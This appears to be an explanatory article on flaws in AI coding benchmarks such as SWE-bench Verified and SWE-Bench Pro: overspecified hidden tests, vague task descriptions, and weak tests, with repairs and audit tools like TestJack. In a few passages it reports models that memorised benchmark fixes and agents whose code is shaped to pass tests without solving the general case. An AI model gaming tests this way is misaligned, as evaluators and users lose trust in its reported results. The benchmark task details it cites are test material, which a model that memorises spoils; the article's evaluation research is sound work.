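The share of broken tasks also differs from the false-reject rate, because an overspecified test rejects few correct solutions if most programmers happen to make the same choice as the original developer. VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard* reports that Datacurve tried to measure the false-reject rate in May 2026. Datacurve drew 30 tasks at random from SWE-Bench Pro, ran ten model configurations three times on each, and had a model judge whether each patch solved the problem. The hidden tests rejected 24% of the patches that the model judged correct and accepted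 8.5% of those it judged wrong. Thirty tasks is a small sample, and both figures depend on the model's judgments.

### A question about competent developers

A wrong patch that passes a test shows that the test is weak. Overspecification is harder to prove, because a patch that fails may be wrong. Someone has to decide what the specification allows, and until recently this took a lot of expert time.

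Aggarwal and Hu had two model graders do it by answering one question about each task. Imagine several competent developers who work on the repository and know the specification, but not the tests or the original fix. If each of them wrote a correct fix, would all of the fixes pass? Contrived fixes do not count, and neither do fixes that handle only the exact example in the issue. The graders answer on a four-point scale, which the instructions to them illustrate with invented cases like these:

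| Score | What the tests check | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The behaviour described | Clearing a queue leaves items behind. The test clears a queue and checks that it is empty. |
| 2 | Something a careful reader would infer | A function rounds 2.5 down when it should round up. The test also tries −2.5. |
| 3 | Visible behaviour, but only one of several valid choices | An unknown file format should give a clear error. The test requires one exact message. |
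| 4 | How the developer wrote the fix | Saving a name with an emoji crashes. The test calls a private function and expects a question mark in place of the emoji. |

A score of 1 or 2 means that every reasonable fix passes, while a 3 or 4 means that at least one fails. The score depends on the strictest check in the fail-to-pass tests. If a grader can describe a reasonable fix that fails, the task scores at least 3, even if nearly everyone would have written something else.

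The two graders were Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol. They saw the specification and the tests, but not the repository or the reference solution. For each requirement in the tests, they had to decide whether the specification states it, convention settles it, or it is left open. They then had to describe a reasonable fix that would violate each open requirement. Aggarwal and Hu flagged a task only if both graders gave it a 3 or a 4.

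To measure the graders' accuracy, they needed tasks with known answers. For overspecified tasks, they took 112 that OpenAI had left out of SWE-bench Verified after all three annotators objected to the tests, and 75 from SWE-Bench Pro that other researchers had repaired because the tests were too narrow. For sound tasks, they took 157 from SWE-bench Verified whose tests all three annotators had approved and which at least 90% of the top 30 policies on the public leaderboard had solved, with patches that differed from one another. They developed the graders' instructions on 138 of these tasks and tested them once on the other 206:

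| Grader | Overspecified tasks flagged | Sound tasks flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Both must agree | 100 of 112 (89%) | 4 of 94 (4%) |
| Claude Opus 5.5 alone | 100 of 112 (89%) | 4 of 94 (4%) |
| GPT-6.1 Sol alone | 105 of 112 (94%) | 17 of 94 (18%) |

Requiring both graders to agree removed most of GPT-6.1 Sol's false flags. But Claude Opus 5.5 did exactly as well alone as the pair, so adding GPT-6.1 Sol did not improve the results on these tasks. The pair caught 97% of the tasks from the original SWE-bench and 78% of those from SWE-Bench Pro, whose longer specifications state more of the names and messages that the tests check.

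The four false flags may not all be mistakes. In each, both graders pointed to a specific choice that the tests require but the specification leaves open, such as the order of a list or the wording of an error. Nearly all the top policies passed these tasks, so agents tend to make the expected choice, but it may not be the only correct one.

### How common the problem is

On the full benchmarks, the two graders flagged 117 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified (23%) and 258 of the 731 in SWE-Bench Pro (35%). Of the flagged tasks, 39 in SWE-bench Verified and 115 in SWE-Bench Pro received a 4, so SWE-Bench Pro has more overspecified tests and a larger share of severe ones. The SWE-Bench Pro figure is less certain because Aggarwal and Hu had no tasks from it that they knew to be sound, so they could not measure how often the graders flagged sound tasks by mistake.

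The graders also agreed less on the full benchmarks, with a kappa of 0.61 on SWE-bench Verified and 0.62 on SWE-Bench Pro, compared with 0.82 on the test set. The full benchmarks contain many borderline cases, unlike the test set, which consisted of clear ones. Nobody has measured the graders' accuracy on borderline cases.

Wang, Xu and He (2026) asked a different question in *PAIChecker* and got a much lower number. They read all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, looking for mismatches between each issue and its pull request. They found mismatches in 68 tasks, but in only one did a test require exact wording that the issue did not contain. In that task, from Astropy, a user asked for an error that names the missing columns, and the test requires one particular sentence. Wang and colleagues relied heavily on what the developers had written about each change. Aggarwal and Hu's graders applied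 a much stricter standard, searching the tests line by line for any reasonable fix that would fail. The 23% is best read as the share of tasks in which a test could unfairly reject a fix. Evidence from real submissions is needed to show how often that happens.

Some of that evidence comes from the leaderboard, where the top 30 policies solved an average of 31% of the flagged tasks and 88% of the others. Flagged tasks tend to be harder, but this explains only part of the gap. Among tasks that OpenAI's annotators thought would take less than 15 minutes, the policies solved 41% of the flagged ones and 93% of the rest.

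### Regrading the failed patches

If a test rejects correct patches because of one unstated detail, removing that detail should let some of them pass. Aggarwal and Hu tried this on SWE-bench Verified. They collected 2,186 patches by the top 30 policies, from 108 of the 117 flagged tasks. Each patch had failed at least one fail-to-pass test but had not broken anything that worked before.

Claude Opus 5.5 then edited the tests. It received the specification, the reference solution and the two graders' explanations, but none of the agents' patches. It was instructed to loosen the tests only on points the specification leaves open, and to decline if it judged the tests fair. Aggarwal and Hu accepted an edited set of tests only if the unfixed code still failed, the reference solution still passed, and the patches that had solved the task before still did.

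The model produced acceptable edits for 93 tasks and declined the other 15. Under the new tests, 1,331 of the 2,186 patches (61%) passed.

These results don't show that 61% of the patches were correct, because loosening any test lets more patches through, including bad ones. To measure this effect, Aggarwal and Hu repeated the procedure on 79 tasks that neither grader had flagged. They told the model that the tests were fine but to loosen one requirement anyway. Of the 417 failed patches on these tasks, 120 (29%) passed the weakened tests.

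Most of those 120 patches were probably wrong. Five tasks accounted for 96 of them, and Aggarwal and Hu read a few patches from each. In four of the five, the patches they read fixed the reported case but missed a related one that the deleted check had covered. On the other 74 tasks, only 8% of the patches passed.

The control allows a rough estimate. Suppose that every correct patch on the flagged tasks passes the loosened tests, and that wrong patches pass as often as patches did in the control. If c is the share of correct patches, then:

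c + 0.29 × (1 − c) = 0.61

This gives c ≈ 0.45, or about 1,000 of the 2,186 patches. Using 8% instead of 29% would give about 0.58. The control rate is itself uncertain (its 95% confidence interval runs from 13% to 45%), and wrong patches on the flagged tasks may behave differently from those in the control. Even so, the result is hard to explain unless the original tests rejected many correct patches. Among tasks that none of the top 30 policies had solved, 73% of the regraded patches passed on flagged tasks, compared with none of the 30 patches on unflagged tasks.

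In another run, Claude Opus 5.5 received no explanations from the graders and could decline to loosen the tests for any task. It declined for all 79 unflagged tasks and loosened the tests for 82 of the 108 flagged ones, where 49% of the patches then passed. This appears to separate flagged from unflagged tasks more cleanly, but Claude Opus 5.5 was also one of the two graders, so its choices partly repeated its own grading.

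Loosening the tests would help some agents more than others, which matters when comparing them. If every patch that passed the loosened tests counted as a success, each of the top 30 agents would gain between 33 and 60 tasks, and 28 of them would change rank. Agents from EPAM and Atlassian were tied in sixth place with 384 solved tasks each. Under the loosened tests, EPAM's would fall to tenth place with 422, and Atlassian's would rise to second with 438. Some of these gains are undeserved, so the new ranking isn't reliable either, but it shows that unstated details can easily decide the order of agents whose scores are close.

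### Loosening a test

The usual repairs are simple. A test that requires an exact message can check only the type of error, or the part of the message that the specification settles. A test that requires one order can ignore the order, and a test that calls a private function can check the public behaviour instead. The hard part is removing the unstated detail without also removing something the specification requires. Three of the edits in Aggarwal and Hu illustrate this:

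| What the issue asks for | Original check | Loosened check |
|---|---|---|
| A Django login field should limit the length of usernames again | An internal attribute equals the integer 255 | The page contains `maxlength="255"` |
| A read-only Django field should display valid JSON | Data that JSON cannot represent must also appear, in Python notation | This case is gone |
| pylint should move its data to a standard location | The path is the user's cache directory | Any absolute path that names pylint, except in the old location or directly in the home directory |

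The first edit is a clear improvement, because some patches stored the limit as text instead of a number, which makes no difference to the page. After the edit, 22 of the 23 regraded patches passed. The second edit is more debatable. The issue proposes calling an existing function that crashes on this data, but one could argue that a display should never crash.

In the pylint task, the original test contradicts the issue, which names `~/.local/share` as the place for such data. An agent that did what the user asked would fail, and none of the top 30 policies had solved the task. All 30 patches passed the loosened test, but that test also accepts `/tmp/pylint`, which the user didn't ask for. A better repair would accept only a list of locations that a reasonable reader could defend.

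None of the three checks on the edited tests could have caught this, because none of them involves a wrong patch other than the unfixed code. Before loosening a test, an evaluator can write several patches that each break something the specification requires, the way Egashira and colleagues made mutants, and reject the new test if any of them passes. For the pylint task, a patch that saves to `/tmp/pylint` would have been enough to expose the problem.

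Strengthening a test can make it demand more than the specification says. When researchers added stricter tests to SWE-bench Verified in *SWE-ABS* (2026), they had to revise the new tests for 53 of the 500 tasks because those tests depended on details of the reference solution.

### Changing the test or changing the task

SWE-Bench Pro Verified, which Zheng, Shang and colleagues published in September 2026, is a repaired version of SWE-Bench Pro. According to Aggarwal and Hu, the team collected 119 tasks that people had publicly reported as faulty and revised 102 of them. In 75 cases, the tests enforced particular strings, types, orderings or boundary behaviour that the task did not specify. The team checked the revisions by having models attempt the tasks. They also blocked websites where agents could find the original fixes, which lowered scores. For one model, 186 successes became failures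 and only 15 failures became successes. Scores from the two versions are therefore not directly comparable, and a difference between them doesn't measure the effect of the repaired tests.

Starting from public reports saves work but misses faults that nobody has reported. Aggarwal and Hu's graders still flagged 31% of the 656 SWE-Bench Pro tasks outside those 75.

A mismatch between test and specification can also be fixed by telling the agent what the test requires. Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) did this when they revised the benchmark in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, and they never edited a hidden test to match an instruction. If a test checked behaviour that the reference solution added, the instruction had to state that behaviour, but not how to implement it. They repaired 119 tasks with unstated requirements this way and discarded 22 more, including those whose tests depended on how the developer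 wrote the fix, because stating those details would have given the solution away.

One repaired task, from the security scanner vuls, involves listing the applications on a Mac. When an application's own name was unreadable, agents reported `Sample.app`, but the hidden test expected `Sample`. Dan and colleagues added a phrase about removing the extension. No configuration had solved the task before the change, but all five systems they ran on it afterward did.

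To check a repair, they gave the new instruction to an engineer who had seen neither the original task nor the reference solution, and kept the instruction only if that engineer's code passed the hidden tests. A pass is better evidence than a reviewer's opinion, but it shows only that one person can pass by following the instruction. A second engineer might read it differently, make another reasonable choice and fail.

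Editing the instruction avoids the risk of accepting wrong patches, and it can be done at scale. In *Arctic-SWE*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had a model rewrite 1,233 issues in training data to state what the tests check. But editing the instruction also changes what the benchmark measures. An agent given every detail no longer has to work out what the user wants, and if the details are arbitrary, the task partly tests how well the agent follows instructions.

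The evaluator should add a detail to the specification if a user would care about it, as with the names of applications, and loosen the test if nobody would, as with the type of an internal attribute. When a test can't run without a particular private function, and there is no public behaviour to check instead, the evaluator should drop the task. New benchmarks can avoid many of these decisions. *Multi-step SWE* (2026) checks programs almost entirely through documented interfaces, such as the command line or a file format, and inspects source code only to enforce rules that the instructions state.

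Repairing unfair tests can also favour one policy over another. People usually look for unfair tests where a model has failed, as OpenAI did with o3. Dan and colleagues read every task, but they also looked for faults by examining the failures of four configurations, all of which used Claude Opus 5 or GPT-5.6. That search flagged 39 tasks that their reading of the tests and instructions had missed. A test that unfairly penalises only the habits of another model, such as Gemini, would have been less likely to be found. An evaluator comparing two policies should therefore examine the failures of both equally, and rerun every submission after changing a test.

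## Task descriptions that leave requirements open

Suppose a shop asks an agent to add a command that exports its orders to a CSV file, a plain-text table with commas between the columns. The request is one sentence long, so the agent has to settle many details itself, including these:

- Some customers' names contain commas. The repository's other exports put such names in quotation marks so that they stay in one column.
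- The function that writes the file needs a name.
- The shop's accountant will load the file into a program that reads 03/04 as 3 April. Neither the request nor the repository mentions the accountant.

A careful developer would infer from the other exports that the names need quotation marks. A fair grader should therefore fail a submission that splits a name across two columns. The developer can choose any name for the function, so the grader should accept whatever it is called, and the tests shouldn't call the function directly.

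The date order is harder to judge. The shop needs the day first, but nobody could work that out from the request and the repository, so the task is underspecified. Failing an agent that put the month first would be unfair, but passing it would be odd, because the accountant's program would misread the file. The evaluator should repair the task, drop it from the comparison, or let every agent ask about the order.

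An agent may be able to infer the same detail in one repository but not in another. If the shop's other exports already put the day first, an agent that ignored them would deserve to fail. A grader who enforces an unstated requirement should therefore be able to point to the evidence for it. Yao and colleagues apply this rule to the model that writes tests, instructing it to base every test on the task description, the repository's public behaviour and conventions, and the existing tests.

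Agents often miss requirements that the request leaves implicit. In *SWE-RPG*, Zhou, Chong and colleagues (2026) collected 163 real bug reports and feature requests and listed the requirements each left unstated, about 4.5 per task. In one, a user complained that a program stripped spaces from tab-separated files but didn't say that comma-separated files should keep working as before. The 18 combinations of model and harness they tested solved 31.5% of the tasks on average. Depending on the combination, a model grader found that 24.5% to 46.0% of runs failed because of a misunderstood requirement, which was the most common cause of failure for most combinations.

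Some of those failures may not be the agents' fault. Zhou and colleagues drew up their lists using the developers' discussion and finished fix, so some points may be impossible to infer from what the agent had. Their figures don't separate such points from the ones a careful reader would have caught.

### Guessing and remembering

Suppose the hidden tests for the export require dates with the day first, a decimal comma in prices and no header row. The request mentions none of these, and each could reasonably go either way. If an agent guesses each one with even odds, it passes one time in eight (½ × ½ × ½) even when the rest of its code is correct, while an agent that remembers the reference solution from its training passes every time.

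A few such tasks can reverse a ranking. In an invented benchmark of 100 tasks, 20 have three hidden choices of this kind. Agent A writes correct code for 70% of tasks but has to guess the hidden choices, with a ⅛ chance of getting all three right. Agent B writes correct code for 62% and remembers the hidden choices. A's expected score is 0.70 × 80 + 0.70 × 20 × ⅛ = 57.75, and B's is 62. B scores about four points higher even though it writes correct code for eight fewer tasks in every 100.

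Real agents don't make these choices at random, which can also give one agent an advantage over another. An agent whose habits match the original developer's on 80% of such choices would pass a task with three of them about half the time (0.8³ = 0.51), even without having memorised the original solution.

OpenAI reported evidence of memorization in its February 2026 audit of SWE-bench Verified. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One was the Django task, where the model remembered the `edit_only` parameter even though the task description didn't state it. In its reasoning, the model also wrote, "Hidden tests will check new behavior."

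To see how widespread such knowledge was, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models from different companies about each task for up to 15 turns. GPT-5 could see the reference solution, and another model checked that it hadn't revealed too much. All three models reproduced the original fix or exact wording from the description for some tasks. Gemini 3 Flash did so when given no detail about the task except its ID.

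OpenAI concluded that models that saw the problems in training are more likely to succeed because they have the extra information needed to pass the tests. This is plausible, and the `edit_only` case shows how it can happen. But the size of the advantage is unknown. OpenAI didn't publish a comparison between exposed and unexposed models, and it had no unexposed group to compare because every model it questioned showed some exposure. A model could also learn the extra information without seeing the benchmark, since Django's release notes are public and useful to anyone who works with Django.

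Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025) found something similar in *Ambig-SWE*, where they had GPT-4o shorten the task descriptions in SWE-bench Verified by removing information. When Qwen 3 Coder worked from the shortened descriptions, it filled in missing facts from its own knowledge, and the researchers suspect this inflated its score.

### Changing the description while keeping the tests

An evaluator can measure how much a missing requirement matters by giving agents a vague description, a complete one, or a vague one with someone to ask, and running the same tests each time. In *Ask or Assume?*, Edwards and Schuster (2026) did this using a version of SWE-bench Verified with details missing. They compared an ordinary agent that could ask questions with a system of two agents, one that watched for missing information and one that wrote the code. Both used Claude Sonnet 4.5.

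The ordinary agent solved 61.2% of the tasks and the two-agent system 69.4%. According to *When Coding Agents Should Ask Instead of Guess* (2026), a summary of the revised paper, the model solved 54.8% when it could not ask and 70.4% with the complete descriptions. By asking, the two-agent system therefore made up nearly all of the loss caused by the missing details.

The two-agent system asked questions on 69% of the tasks. On the others it did about as well as the agent that couldn't ask (76.9% against 77.6%), so it seems to have detected when it had enough information. These figures imply that on the tasks where it asked, success rose from about 44% to 66%.

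In *SWE-Clar*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) found a much larger effect on 100 tasks based on paid freelance jobs, each worth at least $4,000. The agent starts with an incomplete client request, questions a simulated client, and then builds the software without further help. In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) removed or obscured three to five essential facts in each task. Half of the tasks came from SWE-Bench Pro. In their coding results, they count a task as solved if any of three trials passes.

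| Study | Model | Vague, no questions | Vague, questions allowed | Complete |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edwards and Schuster | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 54.8% | 69.4% | 70.4% |
| Li and colleagues | GPT-5.6 Luna | 6% | 49% | 75% |
| Li and colleagues | GLM-5.3 Flash | 5% | 39% | 71% |
| Trinh and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.6 | near 0% | 9.4% | 69.1% |

The sizes of these drops depend mostly on what the researchers removed. Trinh and colleagues kept only tasks that models almost never solved without asking, so their near-zero column results from how they chose the tasks. Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026), in *Asking What Matters*, removed one to three kinds of information, such as error messages or the expected behaviour, and an open-weight model's success rate fell from 43.8% to 23.7%. *RealSWE* (2026) used task descriptions meant to imitate the sparse requests that users write. All seven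 models it tested solved fewer tasks, but their scores fell by similar proportions, so vague descriptions don't always change how models rank.

It can do so when some agents ask and others don't. Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *LHAW*, made 100 vague versions of 75 tasks from SWE-Bench Pro and again counted a success if one of three trials passed:

| Model | Complete | Vague, no questions | Vague, questions allowed | Trials in which it asked |
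|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 96% | 79% | 79% | 11% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 93% | 69% | 73% | 12% |
| GPT-5.2 | 88% | 69% | 91% | 81% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 87% | 73% | 72% | 0% |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored ten points higher than GPT-5.2 when neither could ask clarifying questions, and twelve points lower when both could. Both comparisons are legitimate, but they measure different abilities.

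Pu and colleagues also used repeated trials to sort the gaps they had made. They called a gap benign if agents reliably filled it and outcome-critical if agents always failed without the missing information. This is cheaper than expert review and is a reasonable first way to find requirements that nobody can infer. But a gap can look benign because the agents remember the answer, so someone still has to check that the repository contains evidence for it.

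The harness also matters. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked questions in 11% of trials here but on 69% of tasks in Edwards and Schuster's two-agent system. In *Dialogue-SWEBench*, King and Flanigan (2026) gave agents a short query for each SWE-bench Verified task and let them talk to a simulated user. With a standard harness, GPT-5 solved 47.5% of tasks and the smaller GPT-5-mini solved 34.3%. With King and Flanigan's own harness, which told the models to list the unknown details and ask about them, GPT-5 solved 58.0% and GPT-5-mini 58.8%. An evaluator who used only the standard harness would have seen GPT-5 lead by 13 points, but that lead disappeared when the instructions changed.

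Some of the gain in such experiments may come from more careful planning. In *Don't Guess, Just Ask* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol did better on three benchmarks when it worked from a written requirements document, even one produced without a user's help. Answers from a simulated user improved the results further.

### How often agents notice a gap

Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues tested this directly in *Ambig-SWE* by randomly giving agents either the full or the shortened description. The agents could ask questions, and the instructions varied in how strongly they encouraged this. The table shows how often agents failed to ask about a shortened description and how often they asked about a full one, where the researchers considered questions unnecessary.

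| Model | Gaps missed, neutral instructions | Needless questions, neutral | Gaps missed, strong encouragement | Needless questions, strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44% | 8% | 18% | 3% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 81% | 0% | 10% | 36% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 57% | 46% | 6% | 93% |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |

When strongly encouraged to ask questions, only Claude Sonnet 4 became better at telling complete task descriptions from incomplete ones and made few mistakes of either kind. Llama 3.1 70B asked about nearly everything, and Qwen 3 Coder never asked. The study counted only questions in an agent's first three turns, so it may have missed questions from agents that read the code first.

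These models are old, but newer ones also had trouble. In the coding tasks of Trinh and colleagues, four leading models from early 2026 asked for between 24% and 36% of the missing facts. This largely explains their low success rates, because the tasks require an agent to find every missing fact. An agent with an independent 35% chance of finding each of four facts would find all four in only 1.5% of trials.

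Trinh and colleagues also found that many gaps are not apparent at the start. On their database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 asked about 61% of the missing facts when it could inspect the database, but only 11% when it had just the task description. This is a reason to let the agent ask the user questions while it works. Li and colleagues instead end the conversation before coding begins, because real clients may not be available for weeks of follow-up questions. In the freelance conversations they studied, about 69% of the requirements missing from the first request came up in the first quarter of the recorded period.

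### Three remedies

Completing the description is the simplest remedy and treats every agent alike. It suits a comparison of how well agents write code, and the tasks can still be hard. GPT-5.6 Luna and GLM-5.3 Flash failed more than a quarter of Li and colleagues' tasks on average even when given every requirement. Completing the description has the same drawbacks as the edited instructions in SWE-Bench Pro V2.

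Accepting every reasonable reading works well for free choices. If the shop doesn't care about the date order, the decimal mark or the header, eight versions of the file are acceptable. One test suite can cover all eight by checking each choice separately, accepting either option, and requiring the agent to apply it consistently. For every task, Li and colleagues confirm that their tests accept a second implementation with equivalent behaviour and reject one with a deliberate mistake. One alternative per task can't cover every valid design, but it catches some unfair tests before any agent runs.

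This remedy is wrong for the accountant's dates, because one of the readings produces a file the shop can't use. An evaluator who wants to keep the request vague in such a case needs a way to answer the agent's questions, usually another language model with access to the full requirements.

The simulated user in *Ambig-SWE* knew which files needed changing, which the full descriptions often don't mention. An agent could therefore benefit from asking questions even if the description had left out nothing important. Claude Sonnet 3.5 solved 60% of the tasks where it obtained file locations and 38% of the others, although the two groups may have been different kinds of tasks.

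It is also unclear how closely simulated users resemble people. *Lost in Simulation* (2026), which used customer-service tasks, concludes that they are unreliable stand-ins. But annotators for *SWE-Together* (2026) compared 156 pairs of coding sessions and mistook the simulated user for the real one in 46% of their judgements, close to the 50% expected from guessing. However, *SWE-WhatIf* (2026) points out that the simulator in SWE-Together sends the recorded user's own messages in their original order and decides only when to send them. Those messages naturally look human, so the result is little evidence about a simulator that has to write new answers.

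When comparing agents, a simulated user's consistency matters more than its realism. If it gives one agent a fuller answer than another because of how they phrased their questions, it adds bias to the comparison. Trinh and colleagues limit this by storing a fixed answer for each missing fact. A model returns the stored answer if the agent's question asks for one of those facts, and "irrelevant question" otherwise. Li and colleagues allow free-form answers but have a second model check each one for accuracy, completeness and scope before the agent sees it. Free-form answers handle unexpected questions better than fixed ones but are harder to reproduce.

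### A separate score for handling vagueness

A reasonable objection to tidying the task descriptions is that it stops testing an important skill, since real requests are vague and a good developer copes with that. King and Flanigan cite a study of recorded coding sessions in which users corrected or rejected an agent's work 44% of the time, while agents asked for clarification only 1–2% of the time. An agent that writes excellent code from perfect instructions may still be frustrating to use when requests are vague.

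A pass rate on vague tasks is a poor measure of how well an agent handles vagueness. Trinh and colleagues argue that an agent that makes a lucky guess scores the same as one that noticed the gap and asked. An agent that remembers the answer also gets the same score. An evaluator who wants to measure how agents handle vagueness needs a separate score for it.

Trinh and colleagues score the questions themselves. Precision is the share of an agent's questions that concern a real gap, and recall is the share of gaps that its questions resolve. Their Ask-F1 score combines the two:

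Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

An agent that resolves four of five gaps by asking 50 questions, only four of them relevant, has a recall of 80% and a precision of 8%. Its Ask-F1 is 14.5%, so an agent can't score well by asking about everything. The score suits tasks where asking is the only way to learn the missing facts. On other tasks, it would penalise an agent that worked out the answer from the code instead of asking.

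Li and colleagues avoid this by testing what the agent has understood. After the conversation with the client, they start two runs from the same point. In one, the agent builds the software. In the other, it answers roughly five questions about what the client wants. The runs are separate so that the agent writing the code gets no hints from the questions. GPT-6 Astra scored 87.5% on the questions and passed all the tests on 67% of the tasks, the best of nine models on both measures.

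The two scores can disagree on individual requirements. Depending on the model, the agent explained a requirement correctly but failed its tests in 6.1% to 7.8% of cases. An evaluator who saw only the failed tests might blame the failure on the vague request when the cause was a coding error.

Also running each agent with complete requirements shows how much vague requirements lower its score. GPT-5.6 Luna scored 26 points lower when it had to question the client than when it received all the requirements at the start, and GLM-5.3 Flash scored 32 points lower. With only 100 tasks, the six-point difference between these drops is too small to show that Luna handles vague requests better.

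## Tests that check less than the specification says

A weak test suite checks only part of the specification, so wrong submissions like the lenient `parse_duration` function can pass. In real benchmarks, this happens in three main ways.

Sometimes the tests skip a whole requirement. One task in SWE-Bench Pro is to change Navidrome, a music server, so that it keeps track of the image files belonging to each album. The task description requires a new database column for the image paths. The verdict depends on a single hidden test, which checks only that a scan of a folder finds `cover.jpg`. Yao and colleagues describe a submission by GPT-5.6 Sol that passes because it finds the file, even though it never creates the column and the server has nowhere to store the path. The repository already had tests that fail without the column, but the benchmark doesn't run them.

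In other tasks, the tests cover the requirement but try too few inputs. *UTBoost* (Yu, Zhu et al., 2025) gives an example from seaborn, a plotting library, where a curve-fitting function must handle missing data. The hidden test deletes the x and y values from the same rows. An IBM agent wrote a patch that drops missing values from each column separately, which works when both columns have gaps in the same rows, as in the test. If only an x value is missing, the columns end up with different lengths and the function raises an error.

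Third, an agent that knows or guesses what the tests check can write code that passes them without handling the general case. This may be deliberate, or a habit the model picked up in training that rewarded passing tests. The code alone rarely shows which, and Yao and colleagues make no claim about the model's intent in one such case. The cause matters little for grading, because a test with a slightly different input exposes the fault either way.

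### Strengthening the tests in advance

The obvious remedy is to write more tests before looking at any submissions. Yu and colleagues had GPT-4o choose where to add new tests in each repository and write them, for about $1.60 per task. They ran the new tests on the reference solution and on submissions that had passed the original tests. When the results differed, two of the researchers decided whether the original tests were too weak. They found weak tests in 26 SWE-bench Verified tasks, all of which had passed OpenAI's human screening, and in 23 of the 300 tasks in a smaller version called SWE-bench Lite.

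They also found a fault in the benchmark's software, which reads the names and results of tests from a log. It misread entries that ran over two lines. In one Django task, it recorded part of a description, "Regression for #9362", as the name of a test. Such mistakes affected 271 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. Correcting them exposed 79 wrong submissions that had counted as passes, compared with the 92 that the new tests exposed.

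With both corrections, 11 of the 45 agents on the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard changed rank, as did 18 of the 44 on SWE-bench Lite. At the top of SWE-bench Verified, Amazon's agent had led an agent called devlo by 55.0% to 54.2%, but the corrections left them tied at 53.6%.

*SWE-ABS* goes further by looking for flaws in the test suites and correcting them. First, GPT-5 writes new tests, loosens those that depend on details of the reference solution, and adds tests for lines near the fix that no test has executed. Next, a model writes mutants, which are altered versions of the reference solution that still pass the original tests. Three models vote on whether each mutant is wrong or just different. The system then adds a test to catch any wrong mutant that passes and loosens any test that rejects an acceptable one.

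The second stage, which uses mutants, matters more than the extra coverage. The first draft of the new tests caught at least one previously passing submission in 190 of the 500 tasks. Covering the unexecuted lines raised this to 198, and using the mutants raised it to 251. A test can execute a faulty line without checking the result closely enough to detect the fault.

The new tests rejected 2,184 of 11,041 submissions by the top 30 agents (19.8%). Yu and colleagues' tests rejected only 105 of the same submissions. The agents' scores fell by 14.6 points on average, and *SWE-ABS* reports that all 30 changed rank. ByteDance's TRAE fell from first place to fifth as its score dropped from 78.8% to 62.2%, while Bloop rose from 25th to 14th.

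How many of those rejections are fair depends on how one reads the specifications. The leading example in *SWE-ABS* is a Django task to pass a database password to another program through an environment variable, whose value must be text. The reference solution converts the password to text first. Twenty-five submissions don't, so they would fail for a user who had entered the password as a number. The summary of the request in *SWE-ABS* doesn't mention numeric passwords. Reviewers might disagree about whether the conversion is ordinary care or a detail of the reference solution.

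A manual review gives better evidence that most of the rejected submissions were wrong. Two of the researchers read 100 of them and recorded an error in every one. They attributed 47% to faulty logic and 35% to fixes that handled the main case but missed others. However, people still had to find the new tests that were unfair.

### How TestJack audits a submission

Tests written in advance can catch only the mistakes that someone anticipates. TestJack, the system that Yao and colleagues built, instead examines each submission that has passed and looks for a requirement it breaks. An audit agent, running on GPT-5.5, works in five steps:

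1. It makes three copies of the repository: one with the submission, one with the reference solution, and one unmodified to show which hidden tests pass without any fix.
2. It splits the specification into clauses and notes, for each one, whether the hidden tests cover it and whether the submission implements it.
3. It looks for likely faults. It checks code in the submission that the hidden tests never execute, signs that the code is shaped to the tests, and more general defects.
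4. For each suspected fault, it writes a test that must fail on the submission and pass on the reference solution.
5. It writes a report explaining the fault, the clause that the submission breaks, and why the hidden tests missed it.

The reviewer agent then judges each new test as valid, questionable or invalid, relying only on the task description to decide what is required. For example, it rejects tests that demand an exact error message or a particular order unless the description or the project's established public behaviour requires it.

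A test that meets all these conditions is called a witness test. It checks something the specification requires, and the reference solution passes it while the submission fails. For the lenient `parse_duration` function, "1h30 must raise an error" would be a witness test. One witness test is enough to show that a submission violates the specification, and anyone who doubts the verdict can rerun it.

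### Blaming the submission or the prompt

Some requirements are only implied, so a submission may fail a witness test because the task description was unclear. TestJack has a rule for deciding which is at fault. It counts a model as missing a requirement if most of that model's passing submissions on the task fail the test. The rule then has three cases:

- If the audit agent can quote a clause that states the requirement, the failure counts against the submission, however many models missed it.
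- If no clause states it but no more than half of the models missed it, the failure still counts against the submission. The success of the others suggests that a reader can infer the requirement.
- If no clause states it and more than half of the models missed it, the fault lies with the description, and the failure doesn't count.

One case of the third kind comes from Textual, a library for text-based interfaces. The task adds a flag called `is_following_end` to a scrolling log but doesn't define it. The flag could mean that the view is at the end of the log, or that it is at the end and will keep scrolling as new lines arrive. The reference solution uses the second meaning. All 30 submissions the researchers examined used the first and failed the test.

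The rule measures what models do, which is only a rough guide to what a reader could infer. Yao and colleagues point out that models may recognise an implied requirement and ignore it, because training on tests doesn't reward behaviour that no test checks. Models may also misread the specification in the same way. Conversely, if three of five models happen to make the same free choice as the reference solution, the other two could lose their passes for a reasonable alternative. A policy's score therefore depends partly on which other models are in the pool.

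### One in three passes refuted

Yao and colleagues audited 4,487 passing submissions from five benchmarks, and TestJack refuted 1,545 of them. The submissions came from versions of Claude Opus, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, although GPT-5.6 Sol produced all the submissions for SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro. The last two columns give the success rate over all trials, including those that had already failed.

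| Benchmark | Passing | Refuted | Share refuted | Success rate before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE | 2,848 | 1,240 | 43.5% | 45.7% | 25.8% |
| SkillsBench | 55 | 10 | 18.2% | 64.7% | 52.9% |
| SWE-Marathon | 28 | 15 | 53.6% | 35.4% | 16.5% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 805 | 61 | 7.6% | 80.5% | 74.4% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 751 | 219 | 29.2% | 51.4% | 36.4% |
| All five | 4,487 | 1,545 | 34.4% | 50.6% | 33.2% |

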